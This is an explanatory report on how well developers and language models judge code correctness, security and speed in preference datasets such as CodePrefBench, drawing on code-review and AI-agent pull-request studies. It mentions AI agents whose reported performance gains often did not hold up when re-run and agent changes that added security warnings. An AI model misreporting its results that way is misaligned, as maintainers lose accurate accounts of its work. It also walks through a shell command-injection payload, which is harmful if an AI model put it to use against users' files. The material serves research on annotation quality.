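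That interval is valid only if the pairs are unrelated, but Liu and colleagues drew all 352 from the 121 EvalPerf tasks, an average of nearly three per task. A developer who misunderstands what makes one task slow may get all of its pairs wrong. Miller recommends a larger, "clustered" standard error for questions that come in groups, and found that it was about three times the simple one for a reading test with many questions per passage. With about three pairs per task, the standard error could be up to √2.9, or about 1.7, times as large if a rater always did equally well on all pairs from the same task. The interval would then run from about −4 to 16 points, which includes zero.

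Another correction can narrow the interval instead of widening it. The developers and the model judged the same pairs, so if both found the same ones hard, some of the chance variation cancels out when we compare their scores. Miller therefore recommends comparing raters pair by pair, which gives a narrower interval when their scores tend to rise and fall together. The published totals don't include the pair-by-pair answers this requires, so we can't tell which correction matters more.

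Picking the best of ten models after seeing the results also exaggerates the gap, because the top model was probably lucky. The ten models averaged 79.1%, 4.2 points above the developers. All ten scored higher than the developers, which suggests that the result isn't an accident involving one model. But this is weaker evidence than ten independent wins, because every model judged the same pairs and was compared with the same human score. If the developers got an unlucky set of pairs, that would affect all ten comparisons.

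The ten models' lead also looks less impressive when we count mistakes. By the same reconstruction, only four of them chose the slower program less often than the developers did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it about as often, and the other five chose it more often, in about 73 to 79 pairs. Those five still scored higher than the developers because they almost always picked a side and were right more than three-quarters of the time. The evidence therefore suggests that generalist developers were roughly as good as the large models of 2024 at recognising faster code when they had an opinion, but had one less often.

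The correctness result is much more certain. The same calculation gives the developers a lead of 12 to 20 points. Each task contributed at most two pairs, so allowing for related pairs widens the interval only to about 10 to 22. But none of these intervals accounts for which developers were chosen. A different team of 18 might have done better or worse, and Liu and colleagues report only the majority votes, so we can't tell how much individual developers differed.

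### Was it a fair contest?

The models' prompt discouraged ties by asking for brief feedback followed by a conclusion of the form "[CODE_?] is better than [CODE_?] on the mentioned criteria". It did not offer a tie as an option, though a model that broke the format and called the programs equal received half a point. The developers could mark two programs as equal, and often did.

Instructions can greatly change the number of ties. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave model judges increasingly strict prompts to ignore citations and source labels when comparing two answers. With the stricter prompts, the judges still told right answers from wrong ones at least 93% of the time, but they began to declare ties when both answers were right and human annotators had confirmed that one was better supported. The judges' underlying ability hadn't changed, so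 a high tie rate can reflect the instructions as well as the rater's skill.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of ties. Ties between equal answers are correct, ties on borderline cases are reasonable, and ties on pairs with a real difference lose information. Liu and colleagues removed pairs without a clear winner, so nearly every tie in CodePrefBench should be of the third kind. The developers may not have known this, and someone who expects some pairs to be equal will declare more ties than someone who knows that one program always has a flaw.

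Studies of model judges give some idea of how the developers might have answered if they had been forced to choose. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge first scored answers one at a time and often gave two answers the same score. When asked to choose directly between the answers in 3,662 such pairs where one was better, it chose correctly 78.5% of the time. If the developers had done equally well on their 153 tied security pairs, their score would have risen from 59.7% to about 81%.

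Forcing a choice can also produce noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models whose scores for competing answers differed on average by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. When the models had to name a winner on questions with almost no difference in score, they often picked a different one when asked again. If the developers saw no difference between two programs, forced choices might have been close to random, which would have left their average score near 59.7% and added around 76 reversed labels. Only an experiment that makes developers choose could show which of these would happen.

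Liu and colleagues describe the developers' ties on security in two ways. On the project's website, they describe human preference as "unsure" for 73.9% of the security pairs, but in the paper they describe those pairs as "annotated as equally secure". A developer can be unsure which program is safer without believing that the two are equally safe. The second description fits the confidence ratings better, since the developers reported high or very high confidence in all their security judgments.

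The comparison favoured the developers in other ways. Each human answer combined three opinions, while each model gave a single answer. The developers' notes about manual testing also suggest that at least some of them could run the programs, which the models could only read. Being able to run the programs may explain part of the developers' lead on correctness, since trying a few inputs can reveal a bug. It would have helped much less with security.

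The developers were generalists, which matters most for security because, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, judging it may require specialist expertise. The study therefore gives little evidence of how well a security reviewer would do. It is still a reasonable test of ordinary annotation, as long as companies use generalists to label code and let them declare ties.

### Choosing without a stated criterion

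The 145 general-preference pairs come from 309 coding tasks in two benchmarks, BigCodeBench-Hard and LBPP. Liu and colleagues had the model DeepSeek V2 write eight solutions to each task and selected the two whose text differed most. Three developers then chose the program they would use for the task, or skipped the pair if they found the two equally good. Liu and colleagues kept a pair only if the developers' preferences did not conflict.

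More than half of the tasks dropped out at this stage. The 145 that remained are therefore the easier cases, in the sense that developers agreed on which program they preferred. Some of that agreement must be luck, since three people choosing at random between two programs would all pick the same one a quarter of the time.

The developers' choices are the ground truth for these pairs, so the developers have no score of their own. The models predicted those choices 58% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and Mistral Large 2 did best at 71.7%. With only 145 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 7 or 8 points, so most of the differences between models could be chance.

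A model's skill at recognising correct code had little to do with how well it predicted the developers' preferences. Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, scored 51.4% on correctness, which is close to guessing, but predicted the preferences 66.2% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65.8% on correctness and 64.8% on preferences. Liu and colleagues note that the two programs in a pair sometimes had different strengths and weaknesses, so the developers' choice was one of several reasonable ones. A model that disagreed may have weighed those strengths differently, so its score on these pairs measures agreement with 18 developers' tastes, not how often it was right.

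## Do developers choose less secure code, or fail to notice the difference?

The developers in CodePrefBench preferred the vulnerable program in about 3% of security pairs and called about three-quarters of the pairs ties. In the process-lookup pair, however, all three developers preferred the vulnerable program, which passes its input to a shell.

When a developer prefers the less secure of two pieces of code, we can't tell why from the label alone. They might not have known the code was dangerous, or they might have known about such dangers but not been thinking about security as they read. They might also have seen the danger and accepted it because the code was shorter.

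### Two differences that are easy to miss

The vulnerable program in the process-lookup pair contains the call `os.popen(f"ps -p {pid}")`. If someone enters `$(rm -rf *)` as the process number, the following happens:

1. Python inserts the input into the text, which becomes `ps -p $(rm -rf *)`.
2. `os.popen` starts a shell and passes it this text.
3. The shell interprets `$(...)` as an instruction to run the command inside the brackets first and put its output there.
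4. The shell runs `rm -rf *`, which deletes the files in the current folder without asking for confirmation.
5. Only then does the shell start `ps`.

This attack, called command injection, works because nothing in the text marks which part came from the programmer and which from the user. The `subprocess.run` call in the safer program avoids this by passing the operating system the name of the program to run and its arguments as separate items, without going through a shell.

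A reader can easily miss this. The word "shell" appears in neither program, and both give the same output for an ordinary number, so trying them out by hand doesn't reveal the difference. Knowing that `subprocess.run` is the safer function isn't enough either, because it is just as dangerous when called with `shell=True` and the same pasted text. Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the pair a tie because it wrongly classified both programs as vulnerable to command injection.

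Choosing between SHA-1 and SHA-256 requires a different kind of knowledge. The difference that matters is the name of the hash function, so tracing the input through the code doesn't help. A reader has to know that SHA-1 is outdated or look it up. Liu and colleagues present this pair as an example of a model's mistake, not the developers'. Given the neutral instruction, most models picked SHA-256, but Gemini 1.5 Pro again rated the two equal. Its explanation didn't mention that SHA-1 is weaker and instead discussed timing attacks, in which an attacker learns a secret from how long a program takes to run. Such an attack is possible in theory but much less practical here.

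### What happens when reviewers know to look for a flaw?

In code review, developers read a colleague's proposed change before it becomes part of a project. Experiments on code review can help show whether developers miss security flaws because they can't recognize them or because they aren't looking for them, since researchers can change the instructions while keeping the code the same.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. The researchers didn't mention security at first. For 80 participants, the code was open to SQL injection, which works much like command injection. The program pastes user input into a database query, so a carefully written input can change what the query does.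 The other 66 received code that accepted negative numbers, which users could exploit.

After the first review, the researchers told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let those who had missed it look again.

| Flaw | Reviewers | Found it at first | Found it after the warning | Never found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 80 | 52 (65%) | 13 | 15 |
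| Negative numbers | 66 | 14 (21%) | 7 | 45 |

The 13 reviewers who found the SQL injection only after the warning must have known enough to recognise it. Most said they had needed a reminder to think about security, though a few had noticed the problem earlier and doubted themselves. The 15 who never found it mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience.

The warning helped much less with negative numbers. SQL injection is a well-known attack with a recognisable pattern, whereas a reviewer has to work out how someone might abuse a negative number. The researchers had planted an ordinary bug to check that people were taking the task seriously, and eight reviewers mistook it for the vulnerability.

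This experiment had no group that looked twice without a warning, so some of the 20 late discoveries might have happened anyway. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 150 participants to four groups. Everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of Java, which registered users on a website and contained two flaws. When a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, another outdated hash function.

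| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist tailored to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% for the last result, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

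The paper describes reviewers with security instructions as "eight times more likely" to find a vulnerability, which is a ratio of odds (flaws found divided by flaws missed). Counting both flaws, the group without security instructions found 8 and missed 58, for odds of 0.14. The other three groups together found 127 and missed 107, for odds of 1.19, or between eight and nine times as high. The detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, so reviewers with security instructions found flaws about four and a half times as often, still a very large effect for a change in the instructions.

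The checklists did not add a statistically significant improvement in detection, even though both had items relevant to the two flaws. But the groups were too small to show that checklists don't help. For the logged password, the results are compatible with the tailored checklist more than halving the odds of detection or more than tripling them.

A checklist also gives limited help to someone who lacks the relevant knowledge. One participant with a checklist, who had judged MD5 a good choice, wrote, "I wasn't aware that MD5 was this vulnerable". The checklist prompted others to search the web, which would solve the problem if everyone did it.

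### Not looking and not knowing

Braz and colleagues revealed the flaws and asked participants why they had missed them, and the reasons differed by flaw. Among reviewers without security instructions, the most common explanation for missing the logged password was that they had been concentrating on something else (nine mentions, against four for lack of knowledge). For MD5, the most common explanation was lack of knowledge or experience (ten mentions against five). The one person in this group who noticed the logged password worked at a bank that warns its staff about this kind of logging.

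Developers gave these explanations after the researchers had pointed out the flaws, when it is more comfortable to say "I wasn't looking" than "I didn't know". The randomised comparison is stronger evidence, because the groups differed only in their instructions. It shows that many developers can recognise these flaws but don't look for them unprompted. Even with security instructions, though, about half of the reviewers missed the logged password and about four in ten missed MD5.

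In Braz and Bacchelli (2022), *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, 182 developers answered an open question about what they look for when reviewing code. Only 9 mentioned security, while 23 mentioned performance. After the survey brought up vulnerabilities, 111 said that they *always* consider security. People answer open questions mainly with what comes to mind first, and they tend to describe themselves favourably when asked directly, so the true share of developers who consider security is probably somewhere in between. The low detection rates among reviewers who got no security instructions suggest that it is closer to the lower figure.

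The researchers' interviews with ten developers suggest one reason for this inattention. Seven assumed that security was the job of another team or another part of the system. One front-end developer, who works on the part of an application that users see, thought security mattered more for back-end developers, who handle the data. This assumption can be reasonable for one person, but if everyone makes it, nobody checks the code.

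Forty-four survey respondents said a lack of knowledge or training makes security difficult in code review, while only six named a lack of time.

### What does "which would you use?" measure?

Developers who are asked which of two programs they would use, with no mention of security, are in much the same position as the reviewers without security instructions. Most will probably miss a security flaw and choose for other reasons, which can favour the insecure program.

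Suppose that a share *n* of raters notice the flaw and therefore choose the safe program. Of the others, a share *q* happen to prefer the safe program for unrelated reasons. Then

share choosing the safe program = n + (1 − n) × q

In the 2022 experiment, 21% of reviewers without security instructions noticed MD5. If everyone who noticed the flaw chose the safe program and the other raters split evenly, about 60% would choose the safe program. If the insecure program were shorter, and only 30% of those who missed the flaw chose the safe one as a result, the total would fall to 0.21 + 0.79 × 0.30, or about 45%. Most raters would then choose the insecure program, although none wanted insecure code. If 61% noticed the flaw, as in the group that received only the security instruction, the total would rise to about 73%.

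The 30% figure is invented, and comparing two programs is different from reviewing one. Seeing two versions side by side may draw raters' attention to the important line, or other differences may distract them from it. Some raters may also notice the flaw and choose the insecure program anyway. But the calculation shows how a harmless preference for short code can become a preference for insecure code in the training data. A "which would you use?" label is therefore poor evidence about security, even if it accurately records what the developer would do.

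Inattention is a less convincing explanation for CodePrefBench's many security ties. If the developers marked programs as "equally secure", as Liu and colleagues report, they were presumably thinking about security. That makes them more like the reviewers who had security instructions, so lack of knowledge is the more likely cause. Both security engineers who tested the 2022 review task found the logged password and the use of MD5, which fits this explanation, but two people are too few to prove much.

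### Do developers vote for insecure code?

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, records preferences outside the laboratory. Users vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) classified 1,429 answers containing security-related Java code and judged 644 of them (45%) insecure.

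A statistical test that ranks individual answers by score found no significant difference between secure and insecure ones (p = 0.97), even though insecure answers had an average score of 14 and secure ones 5. A few very popular answers can raise an average without affecting the typical answer. Acceptance was also almost unrelated to security, since 239 of the 536 accepted answers were insecure, which is again 45%.

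The evidence that developers choose insecure code for convenience is strongest in answers about encrypted connections. When a program connects to a server, it normally checks the server's certificate, a digital document that helps prove the server's identity. If the check fails, the program stops with an error. The proper fix is to set up the right certificate, but it is quicker to make the program accept every certificate. This removes the error but lets an attacker pretend to be the server. Chen and colleagues found that 355 of 505 answers about such connections were insecure. They think many users voted for code that accepts every certificate because it was simple and got rid of the error.

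This shows that users valued convenience, but not that they knew they were giving up security. The largest group of near-identical insecure answers contained 32 copies of this kind of code. One included a warning against using it in a finished product, and six had at least one comment about the vulnerability. The other 25 had neither, so a reader without security knowledge would have seen only a solution that worked.

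Stack Overflow votes are also an imperfect measure of which of two programs developers prefer. The answers responded to different questions, and older answers had more time to collect votes. Some answers recommended methods that were not yet known to be insecure, so a vote that looks like a mistake today may have been reasonable at the time.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked 44 professional developers to write Java code that connected securely to a server. The researchers had already installed the server's certificate on every machine, so Java's default certificate check worked without extra effort. Only three participants wrote code that accepted every certificate. However, checking that the certificate belonged to the right server required an additional step, and none of the 44 included it.

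### Do developers know when their own code is insecure?

Developers who use AI coding assistants are in a similar position to annotators, because they must decide whether to accept code they didn't write. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, mostly students, five security-related programming tasks. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and the other 14 could not.

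On all five tasks, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did, although they wrote secure solutions less often on four of the tasks. Participants who trusted the assistant more also tended to do worse. On a task about restricting access to files, those with insecure solutions rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure solutions. This doesn't prove that trust caused the mistakes, because people who knew more about security may have been both more suspicious of the assistant and more likely to write secure code.

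The evidence that the assistant made code less secure is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. When the researchers combined all five tasks and adjusted for differences in experience, the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). Their best-known result is that 36% of people with the assistant wrote database code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of those without it, but the paper's own results table adds up to 21% for those without it. With only 14 people in the group without the assistant, a gap between 36% and 21% could easily be chance.

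Other experiments have also had inconsistent results. Mousavi and colleagues describe a study of 58 students in which an assistant increased serious security bugs by at most 10%, and another of 25 participants in which the coding assistant GitHub Copilot improved security only on more complex problems.

In their own experiment, each of the 44 developers completed one task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and one without it. One task was the server connection, and the other was to let a program read a user's Gmail inbox with the user's permission. On the harder Gmail task, Copilot raised the share of working solutions from 45% to 91%, but it didn't significantly improve security. No solution to either task was fully secure, although the researchers had told participants that their code would be judged on security as well as correctness.

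The developers mostly failed to recognise this. After each task, they rated their agreement with "I believe that I solved this task securely". They disagreed in only 11 of 88 ratings. "Fully secure" was a demanding standard, and people who chose the neutral answer weren't necessarily confident. But the pattern resembles that in CodePrefBench, where developers expressed high confidence in their security judgments and still missed most of the differences. Confidence ratings would therefore be a poor way to decide which security labels to keep.

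These results also show that mentioning security in general terms doesn't always draw attention to it. Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security in their requests to Copilot. One told Copilot to act as a security expert, but the code it first wrote still accepted every certificate. Copilot corrected this when the developer asked it to double-check the security. The researchers then added a request for a security review to the saved conversations, and Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases in which the code allowed outdated encryption. Like the human reviewers, Copilot could recognise some flaws when prompted that it hadn't avoided when writing the code.

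The other developer who raised security asked Copilot to review a working solution to the Gmail task. Copilot recommended changes, including safer storage for the access credentials, but the developer finished without making them. This is the closest example in these experiments of a developer knowingly leaving code insecure, but it is only one person, and the study paid participants even if their code didn't fully work.

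### Which explanation fits best?

Inattention is the best-supported explanation when nobody has mentioned security, because a randomised change in instructions had a large effect. Lack of knowledge explains much of what remains, especially for flaws like using MD5, which a reader can't discover by reasoning about the code. It is also the best explanation for most of CodePrefBench's security ties, if the developers knew they were judging security.

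There is much less evidence that developers see a risk and accept it. Convenience probably matters mainly in combination with the other two causes, when people choose the simpler program without noticing that it is less secure. This could also plausibly explain the process-lookup pair, in which the vulnerable program is shorter and looks harmless, but that is a guess because Liu and colleagues don't report the three developers' reasons.

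A direct test would show developers a secure and an insecure program, record their choice, explain the flaw and ask them to choose again. Those who switched to the secure program would have missed the flaw or its importance, while those who kept the insecure one would have accepted the risk. None of the studies here did this. Developers may knowingly trade away security more often in real work than in experiments, where they have no product to ship.

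### How often do raters encounter insecure code?

AI agents now submit pull requests on GitHub, proposing changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests among more than 33,000 by AI agents. Maintainers merged these less often than the agents' other pull requests and took longer to review them, so they seem to be more careful when a change is openly about security. But rejection was more closely linked to complexity and wordiness than to explicit security topics.

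Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, applied a stricter filter to the same collection and kept 675 pull requests. They ran the analyser Semgrep on each project before and after the change, and found that 104 pull requests (15.4%) introduced at least one new security warning. Command injection, the flaw in the process-lookup pair, accounted for 13% of the warnings. Maintainers merged many of the flawed changes, and often rejected pull requests for reasons unrelated to security, such as inactivity or missing tests. A flawed change may still be worth merging if it fixes a serious vulnerability while adding a minor one.

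The 15.4% figure covers only security-related changes and depends on what Semgrep can detect, so the rate for all AI-written code could be higher or lower. As a rough guide, suppose each program in a preference pair has a 15.4% chance of containing a flaw, independently of the other. Exactly one program would then be flawed in about 26% of pairs (2 × 0.154 × 0.846). The real share would probably be lower when both programs come from the same model, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Even at half that rate, 10,000 pairs would include about 1,300 with a security difference. If raters noticed flaws as rarely as the reviewers without security instructions did, they would miss the difference in more than 1,000 of those pairs.

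## Do developers choose slower code?

In CodePrefBench, developers chose the slower program in about one efficiency pair in five. As with security, the labels don't show whether developers misjudged the programs or preferred the slower one for another reason, such as readability. For speed, another experiment helps separate these explanations, because developers learned which program was more demanding before they chose.

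### What makes one program faster?

Liu and colleagues describe three efficiency pairs to show what a rater can overlook, but all three document mistakes by language models. The paper has no similar examples for the developers, so the pairs don't show what the developers missed.

The programs in one pair differ in algorithmic complexity. One program's work grows in proportion to the input size n, written O(n), and the other's grows in proportion to the square root of n, written O(√n), as with the prime checkers described earlier. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B identified this difference. Mistral Large 2, the best model on efficiency overall, did not, and it chose the slower program for being "straightforward".

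In another pair, both programs count something in a text, and their work grows at the same rate. One uses Python's built-in `str.count()`, and the other uses a hand-written loop. The built-in function is much faster because it runs as compiled C code with a tuned search method, whereas Python has to interpret each step of the loop. DeepSeek V2.5 chose the loop. Liu and colleagues suggest that models may have little knowledge of how built-in functions work inside, whereas the optimisations in a hand-written loop are visible in the code. A developer could make the same mistake, and reading the two programs more carefully wouldn't help, because neither contains the built-in function's implementation. As with outdated hash functions, the rater has to know the answer already or look it up.

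In the last pair, which searches for repeated items, the faster program copied data wastefully but stopped early, which saved more time than the copying took. DeepSeek V2.5 accounted for the copying but not the early stop, and chose the slower program.

### How the input can reverse the answer

A simplified version of that pair shows how much depends on the input. Both of these programs check whether a list contains a repeated item:

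```python
# Program A: compares items and stops at the first match
def has_repeat_early(items):
    for i in range(len(items)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(items)):
            if items[i] == items[j]:
                return True
    return False

# Program B: always goes through the whole list
def has_repeat_full(items):
    return len(set(items)) < len(items)
```

Program B puts every item into a set, which keeps only one copy of each value, and checks whether the set is smaller than the list. On a list of 1,000 items, the two programs do the following work:

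| List | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| No repeats | 499,500 comparisons | 1,000 insertions |
| First and second items match | 1 comparison | 1,000 insertions |
| Second and third items match | 1,000 comparisons | 1,000 insertions |

With no repeats, A compares the first item with 999 others, the second with 998, and so on, for a total of 499,500 comparisons, so B is far faster. If the first two items match, A finishes after one comparison and is much faster. If instead the second and third items match, A loses this advantage because it first compares the opening item with all 999 others. B is probably faster even then, since Python does the insertions in C but interprets A's loop step by step.

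A developer who pictures a list of unique customer numbers should therefore choose B, but that choice would be wrong if the benchmark's list started with a repeat. *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, which rewards a model for writing faster code, addresses this problem by measuring speed on inputs that clearly separate good algorithms from poor ones.

### What do developers choose when they know which program is more complex?

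Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, recruited 73 people with computer science degrees and software engineering backgrounds to rate 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solved the same problem but differed in one of four qualities: commenting, modularity (how far the code is divided into separate parts), readability or computational complexity. The 1,030 complexity pairs came from public collections of human-written algorithms.

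The rating form stated which program was more complex, explained the term, and asked which program the expert would most likely choose in daily work. The experts had also passed a test that required them to classify all eight pairs correctly. An expert who chose the more complex program therefore preferred it despite knowing it was more complex.

Three experts rated each pair of programs on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer one) to 5 (strongly prefer the other), with no neutral option. On the complexity pairs, two experts' ratings differed by 1.67 points on average, compared with 1.94 if they had picked numbers at random, so one expert's rating was a poor guide to another's. They disagreed more about commenting (1.93) and modularity (1.81), and less about readability (1.49).

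This spread also shows that the experts did not share a preference for the less complex program. If all three ratings of a pair favour the same program, they can differ by at most 1.33 points on average. The actual average is higher, so the experts must have chosen different programs in at least a sixth of the pairs, and probably far more.

Mokhova and colleagues show five of the complexity pairs with ratings from the experts and from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The ratings run from 0, a strong preference for the more complex program, to 5, a strong preference for the less complex one.

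| Task | More complex program | Less complex program | Experts | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor | Repeated subtraction | Division, with extra results | 1, 3, 1 | 0 |
| Longest common subsequence | Plain recursion | Table of saved results | 2, 3, 5 | 5 |
| Greatest common divisor | Plain Euclidean algorithm | Extended Euclidean algorithm | 0, 2, 2 | 0 |
| Choosing items within a weight limit | Trying every combination | Table of saved results | 3, 2, 1 | 0 |
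| Sorting | Bubble sort | Merge sort | 1, 3, 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 15 expert ratings favour the more complex program. The researchers drew these examples from pairs on which at least one expert disagreed with GPT-5-mini, so this proportion isn't an estimate for the whole dataset. But the ratings show that experienced programmers sometimes choose bubble sort over merge sort when the form lists bubble sort as more complex.

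A "more complex" program is not always slower, because Mokhova and colleagues' definition of complexity covers memory as well as time. In the third pair, the "less complex" program does more arithmetic because it calculates numbers the task doesn't need. All three experts preferred the other, plainer program, giving up little or no speed. One explained that clarity and simplicity usually matter more when only the divisor is required.

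In a clearer example of a deliberate trade, one expert slightly preferred the plain recursion for finding the longest sequence of letters that appears in the same order in two strings. The expert wrote, "Even if more complex, the comments are much more precise", and thought that a known, working algorithm was acceptable anywhere if it had good comments.

However, the form did not show how much more complex the program was. For two strings of 20 letters with no letters in common, the standard recursive method makes more than 100 billion function calls, while the other program fills in a table of about 400 cells. An expert who knew this might still have chosen the recursion for a teaching example, but probably not for "anywhere". So a developer can choose slower code deliberately and still misjudge how much slower it is.

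Mokhova and colleagues also asked for written reasons only when an expert had chosen 2 or 3, a mild preference, so an expert who strongly preferred bubble sort didn't have to explain why. Nobody rated the same pairs without the labels, so we can't tell how many choices changed because the experts knew which program was more complex.

### How do models compare with the experts?

Mokhova and colleagues also tested whether 13 models chose code that matched their stated preferences. They first asked each model to choose between two descriptions, such as "more computationally complex code" and "less computationally complex code", and then between the two corresponding programs.

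Across all four qualities, GPT-5-mini's choices matched its stated preferences only 25% of the time, compared with 27% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 35% for Gemini 3 Flash. Random choices would match half the time, so these models usually chose the opposite of their stated preferences. Some smaller models matched far more often, but only because they kept choosing the option in the same position. Qwen3-8B matched 90% of the time, but its choice changed every time the researchers swapped the order of the options. Developers' choices might also differ from their stated preferences, but the study didn't test the experts for this.

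Five of the models then rated the pairs on the same scale as the experts. Most gave mainly extreme ratings, while the experts' ratings were more balanced. GPT-5-mini came closest to the experts' overall distribution. On complexity, the two distributions differed by 0.12, where 0 means identical, but GPT-5-mini's ratings of individual pairs were on average 1.71 points from the experts' mean. The coding model Qwen3-Coder-30B had a less similar distribution (0.38), but its ratings were on average only 1.09 points from the mean.

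These distances don't show that Qwen3-Coder agreed with the experts more than they agreed with each other. The experts' figure of 1.67 is the distance between two individuals, whereas each model's figure is its distance from an average of three people. Averages tend to fall near the middle of the scale, so a model can stay fairly close to them by avoiding extreme answers.

GPT-5-mini's explanations also contained errors about speed. It strongly preferred bubble sort, partly on the grounds that the merge sort program did a lot of copying, which could make it slower. Copying does take time, but on 1,000 shuffled items, bubble sort makes about 500,000 comparisons and merge sort about 10,000. Merge sort should be much faster except on short or nearly sorted lists. A model trained to imitate such ratings would learn to prefer simple code and to overestimate its speed.

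### Can programmers predict which code is faster?

Apart from CodePrefBench, experiments in which programmers predict which of two programs runs faster seem to be rare. The nearest evidence comes from changes programmers make to speed up real software, since each change is in effect a prediction that the new version will be faster.

These predictions are often right, but not reliably. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 98 JavaScript optimisations, 16% of which made performance worse on at least one JavaScript engine, the software that runs JavaScript code. The same change can help users of one browser and slow the code down for users of another. In another study the paper cites, 19.6% of commits to Hadoop, a data-processing system, caused at least one significant slowdown, as did 67.4% of commits to RxJava, a programming library. Most of those programmers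 were presumably working on something other than speed and didn't expect their changes to affect it.

Programmers also tend to rely on reading code instead of measuring its speed. In research that Qi and colleagues review, developers found performance bugs far more often by reading code than by profiling (recording where a running program spends its time). Only about a third of performance reports for Firefox and Chrome included a measurement.

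Measuring speed isn't simple either. The order in which a build tool links the parts of a program can change its running time enough to turn an apparent speed-up into a slowdown. Programmers who test their guesses about speed may therefore get misleading feedback, which makes it harder to learn from those guesses.

These percentages suggest that even programmers who know the code well often misjudge its speed. They don't measure how often developers misjudge a simple pair, because the speed of large projects is harder to predict than that of CodePrefBench's short functions.

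### Do maintainers accept faster code?

Peng, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?*, compared 1,130 performance-related pull requests by AI agents with 1,130 by people. Project maintainers merged 73.3% of the human pull requests and 54.4% of the agents', so they don't object to performance work in general. If they valued readability much more than speed, we might expect them to have rejected more of these changes.

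The two groups used similar kinds of optimisation, and their changes had nearly the same effect on the number of separate paths through the code, a rough measure of how hard it is to follow. The agents' changes were larger, with a median of 130.5 lines compared with 81. Harder-to-read code could explain part of the gap, but these measurements don't show that it did.

Maintainers also reject agents' performance changes more often than agents' other changes (36.5% versus 22.7%), according to *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025). The paper reports higher rejection rates for user interfaces than for low-level work such as compilers, but suggests that the size of a change may matter more than its type.

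Mitul, Opu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Agentic AI Systems Deal With Software Energy Concerns?*, make a stronger claim about a related goal, saving energy. They identified 216 agent pull requests that dealt with energy use and found that maintainers accepted the ones meant to reduce it less often than most of the others. They attribute the lower acceptance rate to the changes' effect on maintainability, but they inferred this from the larger size of the changes and did not look at the reasons reviewers gave.

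They also point out that maintainers accepted all five changes that gave up energy efficiency to improve something else, but this is weak evidence. Maintainers accepted about 87% of the energy-related changes overall, and at that rate they would accept all of any five changes about half the time.

#### Is readability the reason?

Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 performance changes by AI agents to see why maintainers accept or reject them. Maintainers had merged 57% of the 1,105 changes that had been either merged or rejected. Nobody gave a reason for 61% of the rejections. An objection to the design, which might include readability, was involved in 6%, and doubts about the performance benefit were involved in another 6%.

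Some indirect evidence suggests that simplicity matters. In the typical merged change, 26% of the changed lines were deletions, compared with 15% in the typical rejected one. This difference also appeared among changes by the same agent and within the same repository. Maintainers seemed to prefer changes that replaced existing code to those that added new mechanisms, such as a cache.

Qi and colleagues also gave a language model 40 pairs of changes, each with one merged and one rejected change by the same agent in the same repository. Without being given the outcomes, the model rated the merged change as easier to read and trust in 31 pairs. These are a model's ratings, so they don't establish what the maintainers were thinking.

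A repository's record of merging agents' pull requests was more closely linked to acceptance than any feature of the code. Where maintainers had previously merged at most 40% of these requests, they accepted 33% of the performance changes, compared with 84% where they had merged over 90%. Many decisions may therefore reflect a project's attitude to AI agents more than the trade-off between speed and readability.

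Some of the explanations that maintainers did give show careful judgment about speed. In one project, an agent delayed loading some software components and reported that startup time fell from about 170 to 13 milliseconds. The maintainer rejected the change because every session would need those components anyway, so it only postponed the work. In another project, a maintainer accepted a change without a benchmark because it was easy to review. Readability counted in favor of that change, but it did not conflict with speed.

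Such conflicts also seem to be uncommon in code written by people. Qi and colleagues cite a study of 570 performance fixes by human developers, who weighed maintainability or readability against the fix in only a minority of cases.

#### Was the rejected code really faster?

A small pilot by Qi and colleagues suggests that maintainers who rejected speed improvements often gave up no speed. The researchers re-ran 23 rejected changes whose developers had reported measurements. The claimed improvement held up in six cases and partly in four. It didn't hold up in the other 13, and six of those changes made the program slower. The researchers ran each test only three times, mostly on inputs that AI agents had built, so the results are not precise estimates.

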